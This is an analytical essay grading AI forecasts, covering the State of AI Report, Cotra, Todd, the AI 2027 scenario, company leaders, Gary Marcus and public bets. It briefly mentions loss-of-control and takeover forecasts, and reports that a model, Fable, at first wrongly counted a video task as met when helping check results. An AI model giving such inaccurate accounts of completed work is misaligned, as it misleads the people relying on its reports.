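The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) gives a reason for every verdict, so readers can check the five "partial" ones. One prediction was that an attack using deepfakes or AI agents would trigger an emergency debate at NATO or the UN. The UN Security Council did discuss AI risks, but the authors found no emergency debate triggered by an attack. Another was that President Trump would ban state AI laws by executive order and the Supreme Court would strike the order down. Trump issued an order against state AI laws, but the Court did not strike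 it down. In both cases the likelier part of the prediction came true, or nearly did, and the bolder part didn't, so giving half credit rewards forecasters for adding a bold claim to a safe one.

A third partial went to the prediction that opposition to data centers would sway some of the 2026 midterm elections, which hadn't taken place when the authors graded it. Another, from the 2024 round, went to a prediction that a media company using generative AI would face an investigation over its misuse in that year's US election, with the explanation "Not yet, but there's still time."

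The authors tell readers to treat partials "with appropriate suspicion", but some of the hits are doubtful too:

- AI agents were supposed to surpass human performance in rich game environments. The reason for the hit is that two systems made "progress in this direction".
- A small image-recognition model was supposed to match the record with a tenth of the parameters. The model cited fell short of the record, at 89.5% against 90.9%, and had about a fifth of the parameters.
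- An AI-generated song was supposed to reach the top ten of the US Billboard chart or Spotify's top hits of 2024. The authors cite one song that had "already" done this and another that reached number 27 in Germany.
- A large AI company was supposed to acquire a maker of AI chips. The 2024 edition broadened this to "acquires or builds", and the authors counted companies' work on their own chips. They disclose the change, although they also say that they never edit the original wording.

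A stricter grader who counted these four hits and the "not yet" partial as misses would lower the success rate modestly, from 48% to 42% for full hits alone and from 57% to 51% with half credit for partials.

It is harder to say whether 48% is good, because nobody has estimated how often events like those on the list happen. The forecasters argue that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of their predictions are about unusual events, such as a particular acquisition collapsing. That is fair for many of them, but several of the correct predictions were that little would change, such as Nvidia keeping its market position, global AI governance staying voluntary, and no self-driving car company driving more than 15 million miles in 2019.

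In July 2026 the authors also broke the record down by topic. With half credit, they scored 75% on ten predictions about the AI industry and 63% on sixteen about research, but only 38% on four about investment and 38% on four about geopolitics. Changing one verdict can move the score for either of the last two topics by 25 points. They say most misses were wrong about timing, but they still count them as misses. For example, they predicted in 2023 that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model within the year.

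### Cotra's forecasts for 2025

Cotra submitted her forecasts to AI Digest's survey on 13 December 2024, about a week before OpenAI announced o3. In Planned Obsolescence, she reviewed them and found that they were somewhat too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. She had also expected slightly more public concern about AI than there was.

Her largest error was on revenue. She forecast about $17 billion for the three companies, close to the enthusiasts' median of $16 billion, and the outcome was about $30.5 billion. At first she attributed the error to misreading the question as asking for revenue over the full year, which did come to about $17 billion. Then she realized that the misreading hadn't affected her forecast, because she had multiplied the survey's starting figure by the growth she expected. The survey had given everyone a starting figure that was too low. Her growth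 rate would have given about $24 billion with the corrected figure.

Her explanation fit the numbers perfectly but was wrong, and she could tell only because she remembered how she had made the forecast. Most forecasters who review a number a year later don't remember how they arrived at it.

### Her time horizon forecast for 2026

Cotra's forecasts for 2026 stayed close to existing trends. On Epoch AI's index, which combines 37 benchmarks, the best model scored 154 in January. The index had been rising by 15.5 points a year, and her median forecast for December was 169. She thought a score of 169 would correspond to about 80% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a level AI passed well before September.

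In early March, she explained in Planned Obsolescence (2026) how she had arrived at her 24-hour median for the 50% time horizon. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied slightly under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and she added a few hours because progress might have sped up more recently. After METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, she concluded that AI was very unlikely to still be failing half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months. Her new guess was over 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could measure it.

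Her new guess may turn out to be further off than the old one. The best models were at about 40 hours in November. Against that level, her January median was too low by a factor of 1.7, and her new guess of 100 hours is too high by a factor of 2.5. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks since March, but her January range at least included 40 hours.

### Ten tasks at 80% and 20%

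Cotra also named ten tasks for AI in January. She gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do each of five tasks by the end of 2026, and about a 20% chance for each of the other five. She reviewed all ten as of 13 August in Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Area | About 80% likely | August status | About 20% likely | August status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Met | Win at Slay the Spire 2 as often as a top player | Not met |
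| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Not met |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video from one paragraph | Not met, but on track | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | Not met |
| Making games | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst that sell | Probably met | Make a ten-hour text adventure as good as an acclaimed one | Not met |
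| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Met | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Disputed |

The Olympiad was the clearest result, because several AI systems got perfect scores in July. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May after about 112,000 steps over several months, and in June another Anthropic model, Fable, finished a related game in about 50 hours. Sellers advertise some visual novels as almost entirely AI-made. Cotra suspects that the makers did more than type one paragraph, but she thinks AI could meet her conditions with a good setup.

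In Slay the Spire 2, a card game, AI agents won six of ten games at the easiest level and none of 21 at a level two steps harder. By August, Cotra was comparing the agents with a top player who had practiced for 50 hours, a limit she hadn't stated in January. The limit made the comparison easier for AI, but the agents still fell well short.

She had Fable and Sol, an OpenAI model, do much of the checking. Fable at first counted the four-minute video as done. When she asked for the best examples, the models could find only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming. A person grading alone might have accepted Fable's first answer, since several companies advertise this kind of video.

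If the year had ended that day, Cotra's Brier score on the ten tasks would have been 0.16. The score is the same whether both doubtful items, the party and the paper, count or neither does. The video forecast was wrong in both cases, as was the party forecast if neither item counts or the paper forecast if both do. Either way, she has eight penalties of 0.04 and two of 0.64. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who uses only 80% and 20% should also expect 0.16.

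Cotra concluded that AI was reaching milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. The ten tasks are weak evidence for this. If a milestone is equally likely to arrive on any remaining day of the year, her probabilities implied that AI would complete three or four of the ten by mid-August. It had completed three, or five counting the party and the paper. That would be ahead of schedule if she expected most of them late in the year, after better models appeared, but nobody can check this because she gave no dates before December.

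She cautioned that she had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks tend to be easier for AI. In January she had also given small probabilities to four extreme outcomes, from 10% for AI taking over AI research to 0.5% for an unrecoverable loss of control. None appears to have happened by early December. Including these forecasts would improve her score from 0.16 to 0.12, as the freebies improved Brundage's.

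### How the authors of *AI 2027* graded a story

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain month by month. It contains dates and numbers but no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it. One of its authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote a similar scenario in 2021 that ran to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said the 2021 scenario could pass for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years".

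To grade the new scenario, the AI Futures Project estimated a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means that events are moving as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, in the scenario, scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points, or about a fifth of the predicted 13. OpenAI's annualized revenue, by contrast, reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion.

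The authors first graded their predictions in February 2026, using data up to the end of 2025, and estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. That figure depends on how they averaged. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The authors averaged within each category and then across categories, so that computing power counted only once, and got between 58 and 66%. The plain average of all 15 predictions was 75%, and the median was 84%.

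The authors preferred the lower figure because they consider computing power less informative than direct signs of what AI can do. The choice is reasonable, but it greatly affects the forecast they drew from it. In the story, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the story's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, while the same arithmetic at 84% gives roughly May 2027 to July 2028.

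The forecasters' grade for time horizons depended on which of their forecasts they used. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central projection from their model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve they originally published, which contained an error. They reported both figures. Readers in 2025 saw only the curve with the error, so a strict grader would use 0.66.

The lowest multiplier, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts argued that this was the most important part of the forecast and that the 65% mostly reflected benchmarks and data centers. Kokotajlo replied that the authors had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the story's starting date. Suppose they had thought AI made research 1.2 times as fast in April 2025 and expected 1.4 times by the end of the year. If the true figures were 1.05 and 1.23, the speed-up grew by 0.18,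 close to the expected 0.2. But measured from the mistaken 1.2, it grew by only 0.03, or 15% of what they expected.

This explains the low multiplier well, but it also means the authors misjudged the present when they wrote the scenario. They also can't observe the speed-up directly, so the 17% comes from comparing one educated guess with another.

In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and put the pace at 70 to 90%, depending on which measures it used and how it averaged them. Its working figure was 75%, up from 65%. The increase doesn't necessarily mean AI sped up, because the project had also changed what it counted. Dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the slow one for SWE-bench Verified, would have raised the average, though the project also dropped the late-2025 predictions about computing power, which probably lowered it.

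They found clear misses in the story's account of mid-2026. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and the leading American companies were less secure than OpenBrain. The largest numerical error was in how many people named AI as an important issue. The authors wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year earlier. They may be right, but forecasters seldom reconsider their choice of measure when the result matches their forecast.

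A pace below 1 isn't quite a failure. Todd points out that the scenario showed the course of events its authors thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecast, so they should have expected progress to be slower than the scenario. The central claim also remains untested. A reader of Second Thoughts described *AI 2027* as two stories, steady progress until early 2027 and a sudden leap afterwards, and argued that the first could come true without the second.

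### Whether outside graders agree

*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), which is independent of the scenario's authors, split the scenario into 53 predictions and checked them in April 2026. Of these, 27 were confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, 4 were behind, 13 were "emerging" and 9 were not yet testable. The success rate is 51% of all 53 predictions, 61% without the untestable ones, and 87% if the "emerging" ones are also left out. The tracker's author considers 51% broadly in line with the 65% from February, but the first figure is a share of predictions and the second is a speed relative to the scenario. Every prediction could be slightly wrong even if the world moved at 95% of the predicted pace.

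The tracker supports the authors' finding that benchmark progress was slower than in the story, but it isn't fully independent, because its author uses the AI Futures Project's grades as a reference point. In March, a reader of the project's blog posted a chatbot's estimate of 70%, which wasn't fully independent either, because the chatbot had started from the published 65% and adjusted it.

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) comes from forecasters who had worked with the scenario's authors but expected slower progress. FutureSearch acknowledges that a story is hard to score because nobody can measure how many details were right or how close they were. The update then lists parallels with real events, such as Anthropic's report in April 2026 that its Mythos model had found thousands of serious security flaws, an ability that emerged as a side effect of better coding. FutureSearch matched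 this to a passage set in late 2025, which would make the story a few months too fast. The story would instead be almost a year too slow under the tracker's match, a more advanced model in early 2027.

Other parallels are looser. In the story, the government has individual "AI safety sympathizers" removed from the leading company. FutureSearch compares this with the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. In both cases officials treat concern about safety as disloyalty, but predicting the first wouldn't normally earn a forecaster credit for the second.

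### Todd's review

In March 2025 Todd argued that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. He also described what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if trends continued. In October 2026 he wrote that about three of these descriptions were on track and that he had underestimated progress in three or four others. He hadn't meant the descriptions as formal forecasts, but he made some formal forecasts after joining the LEAP panel in August 2025.

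He forecast that AI would score 23% on the hard set of LiveCodeBench Pro at the end of 2026. His forecast was closer than the median expert's, but AI scored more than twice what he predicted, a year early. He gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027. If AI does so, his Brier penalty will be 0.86. He had thought that solving hard problems with known answers was much easier than having new insights, and AI closed that gap faster than he expected.

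Todd also lists a FrontierMath forecast of 32% for the end of 2026 as far too low, but he may have the year wrong. The panel's published forecasts didn't cover that date, and the median expert predicted almost exactly 32% for the end of 2025. If Todd's forecast was also for 2025, he missed by only 8 points.

He blames two mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number about halfway between the old trend and the new one. Cotra did much the same when she raised her time horizon forecast from just under 20 hours to 24. Choosing a number in the middle is a sensible way to limit the error, but the forecast will be too low if the faster trend holds.

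His other mistake was to think of benchmark gains in percentage points. When a score doubles at a steady rate, it takes as long to go from 10% to 20% as from 2% to 4%. Someone who sees the rise from 2% to 4% and expects another two-point gain from 10% will forecast 12%, which is far too low. This reasoning fails near the top of the scale, because a score above 50% can't double.

Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast better afterwards. His best example is the 80% time horizon, which he expected to be 6 hours at the end of 2026, compared with the median expert's 3.4. In October he thought this forecast was on track. He may have overestimated revenue, for which his median was $225 billion. By his count, three of his panel forecasts were inside his ranges and two were much too low. But two of those three, the time horizon and revenue forecasts, have not resolved,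 and the 7% forecast for a Millennium problem doesn't seem to be in the count.

### Grading early, and choosing to grade

Cotra and Todd both reviewed their 2026 forecasts before the year was over. A review this early is much more likely to find forecasts that were too low than forecasts that were too high, because a forecaster knows that a predicted score was too low as soon as AI passes it, but has to wait until 31 December to know that it was too high. Todd's title says that almost everyone underestimated recent progress, but he couldn't yet grade his own most optimistic forecast, which was on revenue.

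Cotra's benchmark forecasts for 2025, which she reviewed only after the deadline, were mostly too high. Her 2026 forecasts may have fared differently because AI improved very quickly that year. A fair comparison has to wait until January 2027, when she can also count the tasks AI failed to do.

Forecasters also decide whether to publish a review. Brundage, Cotra, Todd and the AI Futures Project all have a professional interest in forecasting, and most reported embarrassing errors. Someone who makes a few bold predictions that fail and never mentions them again leaves no score to include, so the average published record is probably better than the average forecaster's.

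Newsletter writers often grade themselves more leniently. One writer at Why Try AI (2025) had predicted that a major movie would include scenes made entirely by AI video tools. He found no such movie but called the prediction "directionally correct" because AI video had become popular. A chatbot may be no stricter. Taylor-Watt, in *AI predictions 2025 report card*, asked several AI assistants to grade his predictions, and ChatGPT gave one 7 out of 10, calling it "Directionally right".

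Cotra's 2025 record avoids most of these problems. She answered questions that other people wrote, and AI Digest decided the outcomes, so she couldn't drop an inconvenient question or give herself partial credit.

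## Company leaders, critics and public bets

People outside the field mostly know the AI predictions that company leaders and their critics make in interviews and essays, and few have heard of Cotra's benchmark forecasts. These leaders and critics seldom give a probability and usually decide for themselves whether they were right.

### Altman, Musk and Schmidt

In his January 2025 essay *Reflections*, Altman wrote that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies". Agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Altman hedged with "may", as Amodei did, but the two parts of his prediction were not equally accurate.

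Coding agents did start doing paid work in 2025. Cherny, who runs Claude Code, had stopped writing code by hand before the year ended. Agents did much less in other occupations. In *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport points out that no other kind of work got an equivalent of Claude Code. He describes OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spending 14 minutes trying and failing to choose an option from a drop-down menu.

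The half of Altman's prediction about companies did worse. In October 2026 the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo still saw "zero financial payoff" from AI outside the technology industry, according to Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026). He also saw no sign of faster productivity growth, which is closer than financial payoff to the output Altman described. TechSpot's *We've all been too ambitious* (2026) reports that Altman told a podcaster in August that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines". He blamed the economy's inertia, saying that people keep buying from the same companies and using the same tools.

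Elon Musk's best-known forecast had a horizon of about 20 months. In April 2024 he told the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). HeraldLIVE (2024) quotes a looser version from the same interview, "probably next year, within two years", which would move the deadline from December 2025 to April 2026. He was wrong on either date, because in August 2026 AI agents were still far worse than a top player at the card game in Cotra's review.

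At Davos in January 2026, Musk said AI might be "smarter than any human by the end of this year" and would be "no later than next year", according to NDTV. His predicted date had slipped by a year over 21 months, so the predicted wait had shrunk from 20 months to 11. This is a poor record, but better than if he had predicted "next year" every year.

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made the most successful prediction of the three. In a podcast dated 17 July 2025, transcribed in The Singju Post's *What Artificial Superintelligence Will Actually Look Like* (2025), he called it likely that we would see "world class mathematicians emerge in the next one year that are AI based". In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry. On 10 July, a week before Schmidt's deadline, OpenAI's public model GPT-5.6 Sol proved the Cycle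 Double Cover Conjecture, which had been open for 50 years. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, the model was instructed to work for at least eight hours before giving up, and it produced the proof in one. On 20 July, three days after the deadline, Alpöge announced that Anthropic's Fable had disproved the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture.

Whether that makes AI a world-class mathematician depends on what a mathematician's job is. The security expert Bruce Schneier argued in August 2026, in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians", although he accepted that their results matched those of PhD researchers. One mathematician told Fortune (2026) that anyone could check the Jacobian result, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story" about it. Schmidt's prediction was premature if the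 job is to explain results, but correct with a week to spare if it is to settle famous problems. Since the Riemann proof in November, it has been hard to maintain that AI is far behind professionals at settling such problems.

### Marcus's lists

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, is probably the best-known critic of today's AI. His *25 AI Predictions for 2025* lists 17 forecasts with high confidence, six with medium and two with low, but gives no percentages. At the end of the year, Marcus counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions as correct.

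He got several important things right that people with far more inside knowledge got wrong. He predicted that 2025 would not bring AGI, explicitly contradicting Musk. He also said that companies would hype agents endlessly but that agents would stay unreliable outside narrow uses, which describes the year better than Altman's essay does. With low confidence, he suggested that no model would be the huge leap people expected from GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, and Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *‘It’s almost tragic’* that Altman admitted the company had "totally screwed up" the launch.

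The score of 16 out of 17 is less impressive than the individual calls. Nine of the 17 forecast that something "will continue", such as copyright lawsuits, modest profits, light US regulation or OpenAI's habit of showing products long before selling them, and forecasts of no change are usually safe over one year. Several also lack a threshold. For example, the forecast that hallucinations, the false statements that language models invent, "will continue to haunt" AI would count as correct whether the error rate was 20% or 1%.

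His weakest predictions have been about AI company valuations. Reviewing his 2024 predictions, he wrote that he had been "flat out wrong about investors", who had valued OpenAI at over $150 billion. He then predicted with medium confidence that 2025 could be the year when the valuations of major AI companies started to fall. In his list for 2026, he wrote that valuations "may go up before they fall", which suggests that they had not yet fallen.

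That list has seven predictions, the last of which is about the other six. Marcus expected no AGI in 2026 or 2027, household robots that were "all demo and very little product", more work on alternatives to language models, and a growing backlash against AI that would make it an election issue. By August, TechSpot was describing such a backlash, with anger over data centers and lost jobs. Marcus also wrote that people would remember 2025 as the peak of the bubble and the moment when Wall Street began to lose confidence. Investors have since lost some confidence. Stringham (2026), in *Investor skepticism won’t end the AI era. It will fix it*, cites a Bank of America survey from November 2026 in which a record net 38% of fund managers said companies were overinvesting in AI, and 52% expected a major builder of AI infrastructure to announce spending cuts within half a year. But that record came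 a year after Marcus's supposed turning point, and Todd notes that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic reached $100 billion in the meantime.

Marcus's seventh prediction was that he would do worse than in 2025, because the field had become more open to new ideas. He may do worse, but AI's progress in mathematics is a better reason to expect it. According to Todd, Marcus called Schmidt's forecast about mathematics "pure fantasy". That remark was his worst miss, but it isn't in his own tally because it is on neither of his lists. In another 2025 essay, *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame*, Marcus argued against expecting Nobel-caliber science from AI the following year, because AI lacked sound logic, reliable causal reasoning and originality.

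### One hit in five, or only a little early

Todd judges company leaders much less harshly than most people would. He found that they were the main group that was too optimistic about the 18 months to October 2026, "and only a little". He says anyone who took "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite result. By 15 August 2026 it had settled five of the 12 forecasts it tracks, with one hit and four misses. The misses were Amodei's forecast about code, Musk's about AI smarter than any human, Altman's about agents, and a 2016 statement by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better within five years. The hit was a forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad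 by 2025.

The two disagree largely because they count different things. The ledger records "the loudest public predictions", and predictions usually get attention by being extreme. It can mark most forecasts as misses only after their deadlines, so it grades predictions of early arrival first. The seven open entries include Yann LeCun's view that human-level AI is about a decade away and Demis Hassabis's estimate of five to ten years for AGI, neither of which will be graded for a long time.

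The ledger also grades some claims on something other than what the person said. It marks Hinton wrong because the number of US radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That is a fair test of his advice about training, but it doesn't show whether software reads scans better than people do. The ledger also records Altman's claim that agents "may" join the workforce as a flat statement that they will.

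Under a strict deadline, a forecast that comes true three months late counts as wrong, just like one that never comes true. Todd's rule allows for such delays, but how much extra time it gives depends on how one extends it to longer horizons. If it adds a year to each leader's forecast, Musk's first forecast runs until the end of 2026. If it triples every horizon, as it does when six months becomes 18, Musk has until April 2029 and hardly any recent forecast has failed yet. Schmidt proposed a smaller multiplier in the July podcast, saying that the dates people in San Francisco give for superintelligence were probably off by a factor of one and a half to two.

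A small sample of five predictions by company leaders shows this effect. Altman, Musk and Amodei made one each, and Schmidt made two. Besides his forecast about mathematicians, *Eric Schmidt, CEO of Relativity Space* records his April 2025 prediction that within a year "the vast majority of programmers will be replaced by AI programmers". Graded strictly, only the forecast about mathematics came true, which happens to match the ledger's one in five. With an extra year, Altman's forecast is arguably right within the software industry and Amodei's within Anthropic, so a generous grader could reach three in five from the same facts.

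Schmidt's record looks better or worse depending on which forecast from his April speech is selected. In consecutive sentences, he predicted that within a year AI would replace most programmers and that AI mathematicians would be at the "tippy top of graduate math programs". Straight Arrow News chose the programming forecast for its headline, *Former Google CEO predicts AI will replace most programmers in a year*, and that forecast failed. Todd, looking back in 2026, credits Schmidt for the mathematics forecast.

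Todd's rule seems most useful for forecasts of what AI can do in mathematics and programming, where leaders' forecasts have been close. It is less reliable for jobs and company output. Todd reports that AI had not had large effects on GDP or employment by October 2026, and two of the ledger's four misses, on radiologists and agents, concern economic effects of this kind.

### What a bet adds

Two people who bet on a disagreement have to agree on the wording of the claim. The stakes are also evidence of their beliefs. Someone who risks $20 to win $80 breaks even if the chance of winning is 20%, and presumably thinks it is higher. The last column of the table gives that break-even chance for the side that expects the event.

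| The event | Who expects it, and who doesn't | Agreed | Deadline | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI draws three of five difficult pictures correctly | Scott Alexander against Vitor | June 2022 | June 2025 | 50% |
| AI gets A's on five of six of Bryan Caplan's exams | Matthew Barnett against Caplan | January 2023 | January 2029 | 50% |
| AI can do eight of ten demanding tasks | Miles Brundage against Gary Marcus | December 2024 | End of 2027 | 91% |
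| The AI market crashes | Remmelt against Marcus (not Gary Marcus) | – | End of 2026 | 17% |
| US GDP per person grows 15% in a year | Three bettors against two | August 2026 | End of 2033 | 20% |

Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made the first bet, for $100, with a reader called Vitor. Vitor thought that getting the details of a complicated picture right was about as hard as building human-level AI. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one of ten images was fully correct. One prompt called for a stained glass picture set in a library, showing a woman and, on her shoulder, a raven holding a key.

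Three months later he announced victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, using images from Google's Imagen. A reader of Marcus's newsletter objected that one picture, meant to show a man in a factory looking at a cat, had a robot instead of a man and no factory, and that the robot wasn't looking at the cat. An independent evaluator also ruled against Alexander. According to a summary of *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander, 2025), newer systems failed again in January 2024, and he finally won with ChatGPT 4o in June 2025. He won within the three years he had predicted, but almost three years after he first announced victory.

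The terms had other weaknesses. Vitor said he realized soon after agreeing that counting only the best of several images was too generous, but he didn't try to withdraw. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten argued that once prompts are public, companies can train on them, which makes them a poor test of general ability. Secret prompts would avoid this, but then the bettors would have to trust whoever kept them.

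Barnett, an AI researcher, has bet on both sides. In 2022 he and a colleague, Tamay Besiroglu, offered to bet at even odds that no more than one milestone on a list would be reached before 2026. The list included a score above 80% on every task in MMLU and a training run on hardware that would cost $1 billion to buy. By February 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* gave the pair an 8% chance of winning. Barnett had conceded his part in March 2023, nearly three years before the deadline.

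By then he had also made the opposite kind of bet with Caplan, an economist known for winning his public bets. ChatGPT had just earned a D on one of Caplan's midterms. About two months later, GPT-4 got an A on it, which all but decided the bet, though it formally runs for six years, until January 2029.

The Olympiad forecast in the ledger involved stated odds but no money. In early 2022 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, put the chance of an AI earning gold by 2025 below 8%, about what the tournament's experts said later that year. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, put it above 16%. Google DeepMind's system scored 35 of 42 points in July 2025, enough for gold. Yudkowsky's Brier penalty is about 0.71 if he meant 16%, against 0.85 for Christiano at 8%. Yudkowsky was closer, and his forecast is the only hit in the ledger, though he had committed only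 to a probability above 16%.

### The Brundage–Marcus bet

On 30 December 2024, Brundage and Marcus published a bet, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, that is much broader than Brundage's 2017 forecasts, which were all about single results. Its ten tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without invented cases, producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code and turning published proofs into a form that a computer can check. If AI can do eight of them, Marcus donates $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. Otherwise, Brundage donates $20,000 to one that Marcus picks.

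Three of the tasks are to write Pulitzer-caliber books, write Oscar-caliber screenplays and make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries, all with little or no human involvement. Even if AI manages the other seven, Brundage needs one of these to win. That makes 91% look remarkably confident. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him only a 17% chance of winning.

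The money is weak evidence of what the two men believe, because both promised to donate their full amounts whoever wins. The result decides only who chooses the charities. They also added a note telling readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. He needs only a 9% chance of winning to break even, so he could take the bet while holding almost any opinion.

They worded the bet with unusual care. A task counts if AI could do it with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, so Brundage can't lose just because nobody tried. They made the proof task easier after a mathematician raised concerns about it, and it now requires AI to succeed on 20 out of 20 papers. But a panel of judges will have to decide what counts as "Oscar-caliber", which remains a matter of taste.

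At the end of 2025, Marcus wrote that no system had done more than four of the tasks, "or maybe any". In early December 2026, the bet is still open, with a year to go. The mathematical proofs of 2026 have helped Brundage most. The Riemann proof was written in Lean, which suggests that the proof-checking task is within reach. A judge might also accept new mathematics of that quality as a Nobel-caliber discovery, although Alpöge guided the work and there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. Brundage would still need AI to complete nearly all the other tasks, so Marcus may remain the favorite, but the 17% now looks too low for Brundage.

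### Bets about money

In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus define a crash as two out of three conditions: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, or a quarter in which Nvidia sells less than $8.5 billion of data center products. Remmelt bet $5,000 against $25,000 that a crash would happen. Todd puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at about $65 billion in September 2026, and OpenAI's had reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, so Remmelt has almost certainly lost. The definition leaves out share prices, which many people would find odd. Remmelt would still owe the money if the AI companies lost half their value this month.

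*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) is the newest and most clearly worded bet, and has the longest time horizon. It is on whether US real GDP per person will rise by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others put up $60,000 that it will, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and one other. The bettors measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a collapse doesn't count. The bet is a good test of explosive growth, but it will resolve too late to be useful for judging today's one-year forecasts.

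### Who gains from a bold prediction

Company leaders who say that AI will soon do a programmer's job are also selling AI to people who employ programmers. In the July podcast, Schmidt said he had "a conflict of interest talking about Google" and mentioned research groups that he funds. Morris noted in 2024 that Musk's forecasts about his own products tend to run early. These motives are a reason to expect optimism, but they can't be used to estimate the size of the error, and leaders also know more than outsiders about what is coming. Leaders can also have a motive to predict slower change. When Altman said in August 2026 that the transition would be "smoother and slower", he was speaking to a public that had grown hostile to AI, and a slower transition was the more reassuring message.

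Critics also have an audience to keep. Marcus thanked 50,000 subscribers at the end of his 2025 list, and he writes books on the subject. After GPT-5 disappointed people, Fortune headlined Lichtenberg's article with the claim that the backlash was "validating" what Marcus had been saying for years. Such an article is much easier to write in the month of a bad product launch than in one when AI settles several old conjectures.

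Predictions also tend to become stronger when people repeat them. In January 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026) said Musk, Altman and Amodei had all been wrong about 2025. It changed Altman's "first AI agents" to "fully autonomous AIs" and Amodei's "the code" to all software code. Both predictions had failed at least in part as originally worded, but the stronger versions made them look like complete failures.

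Each camp quotes the other's mistakes. Skeptics still cite Hinton's prediction about radiologists ten years later, and Marcus built a 2025 prediction around it. Enthusiasts can now quote "pure fantasy". Neither camp quotes Marcus's correct forecast that copyright lawsuits would continue, or company leaders' many modest predictions about next year's products. Calculating a fair success rate for either side would require every dated prediction its members made over some period, including the dull ones, and neither Todd nor the ledger provides that.

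## How short-range forecasts of other technologies have held up

For older technologies, analysts have come much closer to counting every dated prediction, including the dull ones. The largest effort was for the US Department of Defense, which wanted a baseline for comparing new forecasting methods. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes the study, which Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group, an analytics firm, wrote up in 2012. Analysts extracted 2,279 technology forecasts from 300 documents by universities, companies and governments. They judged 2,092 specific enough to assess and established what had happened for 1,055.

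An earlier round covered 310 forecasts. In the resulting article, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine attributes of a forecast. They found that only two, its time horizon and the method used to make it, made a statistically significant difference to accuracy.

### Hit rates by horizon

Muehlhauser later commissioned a follow-up on forecasts of ten years or more, as he explains in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019). For that study, Mullins checked 435 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, and reported the results in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). The forecasts covered population, energy and the economy as well as technology. The table shows her results beside the earlier hit rates, which Kott and Perconti summarize in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military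 Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018).

| Study | Horizon | Share judged successful |
|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues, technology only | 1–5 years | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues, technology only | 6–10 years | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues, technology only | 11 years or more | 14% |
| Mullins, all subjects | 10 years | 34% |
| Mullins, all subjects | 11–20 years | 33% |
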